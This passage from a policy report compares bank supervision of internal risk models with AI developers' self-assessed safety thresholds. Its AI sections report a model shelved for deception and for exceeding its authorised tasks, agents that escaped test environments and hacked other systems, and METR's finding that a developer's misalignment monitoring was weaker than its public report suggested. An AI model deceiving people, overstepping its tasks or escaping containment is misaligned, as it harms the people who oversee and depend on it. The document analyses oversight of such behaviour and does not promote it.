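The two studies disagree about which loans are most affected. Behn and colleagues expected more understatement for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected more for risky borrowers, because a bank has to cut a high PD further to save the same amount. Each team found what it expected. Part of the conflict may come from units, since Plosser and Santos measured gaps in percentage points and Behn and colleagues relied mainly on proportional ones. Still, both arguments start from the same curve relating PD to required capital,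 and if that theory can predict either result, neither is strong evidence for it. The link between understatement and low capital is more convincing because both studies predicted and found it.

### Trading losses after capital fell

Researchers can check self-reported risk more quickly in trading than in lending. If a bank's 99% value-at-risk (VaR) is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure on about one day in a hundred, however risky its trades are. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should not exceed it more often.

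*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines VaR figures and exceptions for 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A correct model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after accounting for permanent differences between banks and market shocks that hit them all. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper estimates that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%.

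The exception rate varied widely around that average. Banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. In the calm years their VaR figures were, if anything, too high, so banks do not always understate trading risk.

The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis could have both lost capital and had a poor model. Begley and colleagues reply that banks update their models often, so an honest bank should not keep being surprised. They also compared banks just above and just below the number of recent exceptions at which supervisors increase their scrutiny. Banks just above that number have less to lose from another exception, and they had about five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

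That test helps, but only 24 observations are above the cut-off, and a bank with many recent exceptions may just have a worse model than one with few. The link between capital and exceptions appeared mainly in quarters when the whole banking system was under stress, which is when saving capital is most valuable but also when models built in good faith fail most often. The study suggests that underreporting is likely, but it doesn't rule out the crisis explanation as firmly as the German comparison does.

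### Choosing a softer method

Banks can report lower trading risk without breaking any rule because they are allowed to choose among several methods of measuring it. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) uses the financial reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to identify which methods they chose. Some banks use historical simulation, which replays past price movements. Others use Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios, including combinations of events that have not happened before.

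| Choice | Effect on reported risk |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation instead of other methods | 10% higher |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR to ten days, instead of estimating ten days directly | 13% higher |
| Using more past data than the required year | 50% higher |

Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to make a conservative choice. For example, they were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or more than the minimum data. The exception was the ten-day calculation, where they were less likely to estimate ten-day risk directly, even though doing so gave the lower figure.

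Outside volatile periods, the softer methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so a bank could usually use them without a penalty. The 2026 version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova), finds that banks using a softer simulation method reported less market risk but actually had more of it. This suggests that their lower figures were not simply more accurate.

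### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

The studies infer motives from patterns in the data, but at JPMorgan investigators could read the emails. In late 2011 the bank's management told its Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators about the case, reports that traders estimated it would cost $400–516 million to sell some of their credit derivatives, which were bets on companies' creditworthiness. The office instead bought positions that it hoped would offset the risk, and the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion between January and March 2012.

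The office soon exceeded its VaR limit. In late January, while the office was still over the limit, the bank hurriedly adopted a new VaR model after analysts had concluded that the old one overstated risk, according to a passage from the Senate investigation quoted in Common Dreams (2013). The full report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the new model immediately halved the portfolio's VaR. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. Breaches of other limits continued, and Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013) puts the total at 330 in the first four months of the year.

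Another of the bank's models estimated at the end of February that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe market stress. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The trades went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, in fairly calm credit markets.

The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old VaR model was too cautious. But the bank acted on this belief quickly when the model was constraining it, and dismissed a different model whose result was unwelcome. If a firm looks for faults mainly in models that give high risk estimates, the models it keeps will tend to give low ones, even if every fault it finds is real.

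JPMorgan set the VaR limit itself, measured its own position and replaced the measurement when the limit became inconvenient. In this respect the case is closer to an AI safety framework than to a capital rule. But it is a single case, famous because the losses were so large, so it is weak evidence of how often banks behave this way.

### What a threshold costs an AI developer

For an AI developer, the main drawbacks of crossing a threshold are stronger safeguards and delay. Delay is probably the bigger one, because rivals may release a better model in the meantime. Safeguards take money to build, and their filters also block some legitimate requests, which annoys paying customers.

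The consequences of reporting high risk depend heavily on the framework. A Critical rating can halt development at OpenAI, while crossing CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, changes fairly little. If developers respond to incentives as banks seem to, OpenAI has more reason to rate a model just below Critical than Anthropic has to rate one just below CB-2. OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, though the rating did not prevent a broad release and may have had milder consequences for the company than the framework's wording suggests.

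Reputation gives developers a reason to be careful. A company that declares a model safe will find it harder to win the trust of customers and governments if someone then uses that model in a serious attack. This incentive works best when outsiders can trace the harm to the model. In banking, outsiders often can't trace harm to a bad estimate of the probability of default (PD), which may take years to show up. A developer can likewise hope that an ability its evaluations missed stays hidden until a newer model has replaced the old one.

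The threat of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to test well, because weak testing could count against it if its model causes harm. But a document showing that the company knew about a danger and released the model anyway could also count against it. The developer therefore has some reason to avoid tests that might reveal dangers.

AI developers differ most from banks in what they gain from publicity. A bank does not attract investors by announcing that its loans are riskier than it thought, but a developer can attract them by announcing a dangerous model, because the abilities that make it dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in software or doing the work of AI researchers, also make it valuable. A developer may even be tempted to exaggerate these abilities. Anthropic's announcement to investors about its AI research threshold is therefore weaker evidence of candour.

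Developers gain much less from publicizing other kinds of findings. Help with biological weapons has no legitimate market, though the underlying scientific skill is very valuable. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a worse product. Tests for these problems are therefore more likely to understate risk than tests of general hacking or research ability.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

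OpenAI reported an unflattering finding of this kind in September 2026. Reuters wrote on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

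OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and gave up a release because of the result. This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can change its release decisions, and that developers don't always adjust their results to suit their plans.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. Customers would probably have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions, so releasing it could also have been expensive. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The tests also covered the earlier model's behavior, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

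A bank or developer that reports one result against its own interest may still understate risk on average. In Plosser and Santos's sample, one bank reported default probabilities far above the median even though low-capital banks as a group reported less risk. Outsiders also tend to hear about the tests that led a developer to act, and seldom about an awkward result that it explained away.

### Which studies could be repeated for AI

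No study has yet measured whether developers' own threshold results are too low on average, or lower when crossing the threshold would have worse consequences for the developer. The claim that developers understate danger as banks do therefore rests on analogy, as does the claim that reputation keeps them honest.

Researchers could adapt each of the bank studies, with different degrees of difficulty.

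| Study | What an AI version would compare | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Behn and colleagues | A developer's tests before and after a rule makes crossing a threshold more costly | Rules that start at different times for different developers |
| Plosser and Santos | Results for the same model from its developer and from evaluators with nothing at stake | The same version of the model and similar access, for many models |
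| Begley and colleagues | How often outsiders find abilities that the developer had ruled out, when competition is intense and when it is not | Clear predictions and a record of later discoveries |
| Mariathasan and colleagues | The attempts, tools and computing power used for models near a threshold and far from it | Full details of how developers ran their tests |

The comparison of testing methods would be the easiest to start, because developers already know how many attempts they gave a model and how much text they let it produce. If they published these figures for every test, researchers could see whether testing effort fell when a model came close to a threshold. A developer might have good reasons for changing its methods, but it would have to explain them.

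Retesting the same model would be more informative. A developer has the best access to its model, so if outsiders regularly get higher scores on the same tasks, the developer is missing something. The gap alone would not show whether the developer lacked skill or was reluctant to look. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the gap widened when the developer had more to lose, as Plosser and Santos did with banks' capital ratios.

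The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 observations of IRB loans, while only a few developers make threshold decisions about frontier models. Suppose outsiders got a higher score than the developer on 8 models out of 10. If each side were equally likely to score higher on any model, outsiders would still score higher on at least 8 about 5% of the time. Ten models might be enough to raise suspicion, but not to show how the gap varies with commercial pressure.

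The German design would be the hardest to copy, because it needs a measurement that stays the same while its consequences change. Anthropic reduced the consequences of crossing its thresholds in 2026, but its models, tests and threshold definitions changed in the same year. If its tests became more demanding afterwards, researchers couldn't tell from a single company which change was responsible.

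## Permission, independent validation and the powers behind them

Behn and colleagues needed years of loan records to show that German banks had underestimated defaults. Bank supervisors can act sooner, because a bank needs their permission before its own estimates count towards its capital requirement. They can examine each model and demand changes or refuse permission. AI developers do not need permission to act on their own evaluations. However, new laws make them disclose more about their tests, and a few outside evaluators have begun to examine the evidence.

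### From application to permission

A bank that wants to use its own estimates for company loans sends its supervisor a description of the model, the data behind it and the results of its own checks. In the EU it needs permission for each rating system, meaning the grades, data and methods it uses for one kind of loan. A large bank therefore goes through the procedure many times. The Basel Committee also requires a bank to have used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years before it qualifies.

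Some supervisors also require a parallel run, in which the bank calculates its capital requirement by both the old and new methods but only has to meet the old figure. US rules require at least four consecutive quarters of this. The largest US banks took much longer, and the first of them got permission in 2014.

A parallel run lets the supervisor see a model's effect in advance. If a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) for a portfolio would fall from 100 to 75, the supervisor can ask what explains the drop and whether the bank's default record supports it. But the supervisor learns little from a year or two of calm conditions about how the model will perform in a recession, and the bank may behave differently because it knows it is being watched.

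The supervisor then approves the model, approves it with conditions or refuses. Until the supervisor approves the model, the bank must keep using the standardised approach or its old model. Delay therefore hurts the bank rather than the public, which gives the bank a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model unless somebody has both the grounds and the power to stop it.

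### Validation inside the bank

Supervisors have too few people to check every model in detail, so most of the checking happens inside the bank. Under the Basel rules, people who did not build the model must validate it, and internal audit, or a department equally independent of the bank's lending staff, must review the rating system at least once a year.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls a worthwhile review of this kind "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A bank's reviewers can have expertise and independence but lack standing. At JPMorgan in 2012, a senior manager could dismiss a model's projection of heavy losses.

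Validators examine a model's assumptions and data, compare its output with actual outcomes, and monitor it once it is in use. Internal audit checks that the validators do this work properly, without repeating it. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but the guidance allows exceptions for an urgent business need if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. That exception could be easy to abuse, since a trading desk that has exceeded its risk limit has a reason to claim that it urgently needs a new model.

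In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued SR 26-2 to replace SR 11-7, the standard American guidance on model risk management since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The capital rules are separate, so a bank still needs permission to use its models for capital. But a supervisor who finds a weak validation team now has to connect it to such a violation or practice before taking action.

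SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly. A bank that used a language model to help grade borrowers would have to rely on its own risk management practices to decide how to check the model. American bank supervisors have therefore not yet written down how to validate the kind of system that frontier developers build, even when a bank uses it.

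### The use test

The use test is meant to prevent a bank from satisfying its validators while keeping one set of estimates for its supervisor and another for its lending. Under the Basel rules, the estimates that set a bank's capital must also play an essential part in approving loans, managing risk and allocating capital within the bank. A supervisor should refuse a model built only to qualify for lower requirements.

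The test works by making a false estimate cost the bank money. On the earlier loan of 100 million with a loss given default (LGD) of 45%, cutting the probability of default (PD) from 1% to 0.5% saved 1.8 million of capital. If shareholders' money costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, that saving is worth 180,000 a year. But if the bank also used the lower PD to set its interest rate, it would charge 225,000 a year too little for expected losses. The two amounts roughly cancel, so the bank would gain nothing from the lower PD.

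The Basel Committee accepts that a bank may need different estimates for different purposes, for example a probability of default (PD) over the whole life of a loan when it sets a price. This is reasonable, but it lets the bank price a loan on its real estimate of the risk and report a different one. The German and American studies suggest that some banks did so, since their interest rates reflected risks that their PDs left out.

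A supervisor can look for such gaps by comparing a bank's capital estimates with figures the bank produced for another purpose. In 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA) made this comparison using the PDs in banks' accounts. At some banks, the accounting PD for company loans was well above the one used for capital. The two figures follow different rules, so this doesn't prove that the capital figure was wrong. But banks also have a reason to keep the accounting PD low, since higher expected losses reduce profits. When the accounting PD is the higher of the two, the supervisor therefore has good reason to ask the bank which figure it considers more accurate.

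### Changes, inspections and penalties

Permission covers the model as the supervisor saw it, so a bank needs fresh approval for a major change. In rules from 2014, the EU set two numerical tests for credit models. A bank needed approval if a change would cut its total RWA for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or the RWA of the loans that the model covers by at least 15%. The tests counted only reductions, which suits a system where banks have more reason to underestimate risk than to overestimate it. (Some changes needed approval whatever their effect, such as a new definition of default.)

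Supervisors also inspect models on site. Inspectors can take the bank's loan records, recalculate the estimates, interview the people who built and validated the model, and trace individual loans to see whether staff followed the rules. EU law requires supervisors to review the permissions they have granted at least every three years. If they find serious faults, they can set a deadline for fixing them, add a margin to the bank's estimates, require the bank to hold more capital, restrict the model to certain loans or withdraw permission.

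These powers let a supervisor respond in proportion to a model's flaws. The supervisor rarely has to choose between accepting a flawed model and banning it, because it can let the bank keep using the model with 10% added to its RWA until the bank fixes the fault. The bank has to hold more capital to cover the uncertainty, which gives it a reason to act quickly.

### The European Central Bank's review of models

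The European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. It inherited hundreds of models that national supervisors had approved under differing standards. In 2016 it began the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM) to check whether the models complied with the rules and gave comparable results.

The ECB's teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB had recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 29 per investigation, by the time it published the overall results in April 2021. Its decisions raised the RWA calculated with the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. For a bank with capital of 10 and RWA of 100, all of it calculated with such models, a 12% increase would lower the capital ratio from 10% to 8.9%, a drop equal to almost half of the 2.5-point buffer.

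The increase does not measure how far banks had understated risk, because inspectors were looking for faults and supervisors can add to a requirement when the data are poor, even if the estimate might be right. Some of the additions were temporary. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, subject to corrections and limits.

Still, supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks' own validators had presumably reviewed them. The loans in the German study had also gone through an approval process, yet defaults exceeded the estimates. A single approval is evidently not enough, and the ECB took about five years to re-examine the models thoroughly.

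### What AI laws require

Legislators have so far asked AI developers to produce documents and run tests, but not to apply for permission. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

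| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Assess serious risks before release and send the Commission a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risk assessment | Largely the same as California |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | Developer must disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not involve any | Largely the same as California |
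| Official approval before release | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU goes furthest on outside assessment, but the developer still picks the evaluator and decides whether an exception applies. California requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a rule that the others could use. New York has put its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, so AI officials there will have colleagues who know what a model inspection involves.

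The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. These powers are close to a bank supervisor's powers of inspection and withdrawal, but the Commission has no equivalent of the supervisor's power to approve a bank's internal model before the bank uses it.

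Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The investigations would respond to the companies' own disclosures that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a model that is on sale but not a stronger one that the developer keeps for its own use. A bank cannot avoid inspection in this way, because its model cannot lower its capital requirement until the supervisor has approved it.

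### Proposals for auditing developers

Some proposals would place the reviewers inside the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that developers should have a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Like a bank's internal auditors, the team would check whether the company's risk management works rather than repeat every evaluation. The EU Code of Practice moves in this direction by asking companies to make someone responsible for assurance, such as a head of internal audit. An internal team would have better access than any outsider, but its colleagues would own stock in the company, and it could have expertise and independence but no standing there.

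Brundage and colleagues propose audits by outsiders, with four AI Assurance Levels that tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
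| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The lower levels on this list provide much less assurance than a bank supervisor would expect. At AAL-1, auditors cannot rule out that the company has misled them. The scale is still useful because it would stop a developer from presenting a light review as a thorough one.

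To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that a company could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, and they want researchers to look urgently for alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

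In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Cotra points out that developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection, because a bank validator compares a model with a rulebook, and an auditor without one may certify only that a company followed its own procedure. But bank supervisors wrote many of their detailed rules after inspections showed where banks differed, and early AI audits could inform rules in the same way if the auditors publish what they learn.

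### METR's first review of Anthropic's research threshold

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's assessment of AI that automates research more than once. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this topic in the company's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it.

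Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could take over completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

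This was ordinary validation, and it seems to have been useful. METR found an error, recommended better surveys and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

### The August report and the November declaration

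The question was much closer by the summer. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner explains that the company's models must improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace, the fastest Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

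METR saw the private version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also called it plausible in the private text that the true figure exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. "Less than 2" was literally true of 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

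In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
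|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first filing for investors | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amended filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to identify an acceleration in time before |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
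| 10 November | Second amended filing | Met, on expected progress |

These dates do not show whether METR's work prompted the declaration. Anthropic had warned investors three days before METR published, but METR had been working with the company since August. The filing itself may have mattered because, like a bank's accounts, it was written for another purpose and audience, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. Anthropic was more forthcoming about the threshold in its prospectus than in its safety report. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

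Expectations are a sensible basis for such a threshold because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, so a company that waits for the scores will put safeguards in place late. But a forecast leaves the company more discretion than a measurement does. Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. A bank supervisor would ask for the forecast and its assumptions before accepting a "yes" or a "no".

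### How sure METR was

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review. For this study, METR had access to staff, training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews. METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models.

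The study's main estimate, based on a composite score of many benchmarks, was that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result depends on the baseline period, just as a bank's estimate depends on how many years of defaults it counts. If Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, its later progress will look faster.

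METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. This uncertainty meant nobody could say confidently whether the true figure was just under or just over 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cited METR's public report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted material.

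A bank with a PD estimate this uncertain would have to add a large margin of conservatism. Anthropic's policy has no such rule for the pace of research. Anthropic could have treated the threshold as met in August because it could not rule that out, which was the standard it had applied to biological weapons in 2025. The added burden would have been modest, since crossing this threshold seldom obliges the company to delay anything.

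### What redaction did

Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and where they mattered. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the basis of Anthropic's declaration five days later.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer of them but accepts them as the price of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

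An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined whether Anthropic had shown that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It had a different problem, in that the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions to the review.

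The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and these made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have got too favourable an impression, and could not have known this without the review.

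Secrecy is normal in banking too. The ECB published totals from its review of models, but outsiders never saw most of what its inspectors found at particular banks. The inspectors, however, could act on their findings. METR saw much of Anthropic's evidence but had no power to act on it, and the governments that might have acted could read only the redacted version. Redaction would do much less damage if a public authority received the full text.

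### Independence, access, staff and the power to refuse

In September 2026, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of the evaluators. In its favour, METR takes no payment for these reviews, kept control of its methods and conclusions in the acceleration study, and has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic. It had less control over the short summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it drafted and Anthropic could then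 edit before METR signed off. Independence is the easiest of the four conditions to improve, because standard contracts and rules on conflicts of interest already exist in other industries.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than it had hoped for, though the company could decline individual requests and METR did not get to try the unreleased models as part of the study. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. A bank that refused to show inspectors its loan records would risk losing permission to use its internal risk model, so inspectors seldom have to worry about being refused access in future.

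The shortage of staff is harder to fix. The acceleration study took roughly 27 weeks of one person's time for one question at one company. One such study is manageable, but every leading developer has several thresholds and releases new models every few months. Governments would need many more trained people, and would probably have to hire them from the same small group that the companies want. Outsiders can still have time to examine a model if the developer lets them in early. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2, for example, date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

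The power to refuse approval is the largest gap, and part of the difficulty is deciding what should follow a refusal. When a supervisor rejects a bank's model, the bank falls back on the standardised approach and keeps lending. When an AI developer's evaluation is rejected, there is no obvious substitute, and officials might hesitate to impose a measure as drastic as a ban on release.

A milder rule could require the developer to apply the safeguards for a model above a threshold until an outside reviewer with full access accepts its case that the model is below it. Weak evidence would then count against the developer, as it does against a bank. For biological weapons, this would change little at Anthropic, which already applies expanded safeguards to its general-release models. For automated research, the rule would have to apply while a model was still internal, because the danger arises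 when the company uses it to build the next one. Only a law that covers internal use could give a reviewer that power, and the developer would have to give the reviewer access before its own staff began relying on the model.

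## Comparing predictions with outcomes

Approval and validation happen mostly before anyone knows how well a model predicts. Once a bank is using a model, its supervisor can compare the predictions with the outcomes, which is called backtesting. This works well in trading, where results arrive every day. Loans to safe borrowers produce much less evidence, and an AI developer's threshold decisions produce even less.

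### Counting the days on which VaR was too low

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions from the past twelve months every quarter. An exception is a day on which the bank lost more than that day's 99% VaR. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year on average.

The capital requirement covers losses over ten days, but the backtest uses one-day figures because a large bank's positions can change a lot in ten days. One day's result still includes fees and the gains or losses from trades made during the day, which VaR leaves out. Fees could hide a faulty model by offsetting trading losses. The Committee therefore urged banks to test both their actual results and hypothetical ones, meaning what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous evening's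 positions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier applied to VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

Five exceptions raise the capital requirement by 13%, and ten or more raise it by a third. The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 document, but the statistics in it apply to any test of this kind.

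### Why the penalty rises in steps

The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

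An accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. A model that covers only 97% of days, rather than 99%, should average 7.5 exceptions a year, three times as many as an accurate model, yet it still has about a 13% chance of landing in the green zone. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the weaker model's VaR is about a fifth too low.

No single cut-off would avoid both rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one accurate model in nine. If they waited for ten, they would accept 78% of the models that cover only 97% of days. The Committee therefore made the penalty rise with the number of exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a model covers 98% of days. Under a normal distribution, its VaR would have to rise by about 14% to cover 99%,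 and raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly makes up that shortfall.

In the yellow zone, the multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank should document and explain every exception. The increase should apply if the exceptions occurred because the bank's systems left out an overseas office's positions. The supervisor can waive it if they occurred because markets suddenly became more volatile than nearly any model would have predicted.

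In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic. The Committee allowed leniency only in extraordinary cases, such as a market upheaval that causes many exceptions in a short time. Ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten with separate causes.

### One default rate a year

Shared causes are a bigger problem in lending, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. A bank also gets only one default rate a year for each grade, compared with 250 daily results in trading. If twice as many borrowers default as the bank's probability of default (PD) implies, the PD may be wrong or the year may just have been bad.

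For this reason the EBA considers a single year's default rate unsuitable for checking PDs and uses a ten-year average instead. At the end of 2024, banks' PDs were on average higher than that benchmark for every class of loan the EBA examined. This is reassuring, but those ten years included no credit crisis like the one in 2008, and individual banks' PDs can be too low even when the average is not.

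The EBA also found that default rates on most types of loans to households and small businesses had been rising since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs. Banks may be becoming less cautious, or their PDs may be slow to respond because they are long-run averages. It will take several more years of default data to tell which explanation is right.

### What a year without defaults can prove

In a low-default portfolio, there may be no defaults to compare with the estimated probability of default (PD). Suppose a bank claims a PD of 0.05% for a grade with 200 borrowers, and none of them defaults in a year. This result is consistent with the claim, since a PD of 0.05% gives a 90% chance of no defaults, but it is also consistent with much higher PDs.

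If defaults are independent, the chance that none of n borrowers defaults is (1 − PD)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the PD at which this chance falls to 5%:

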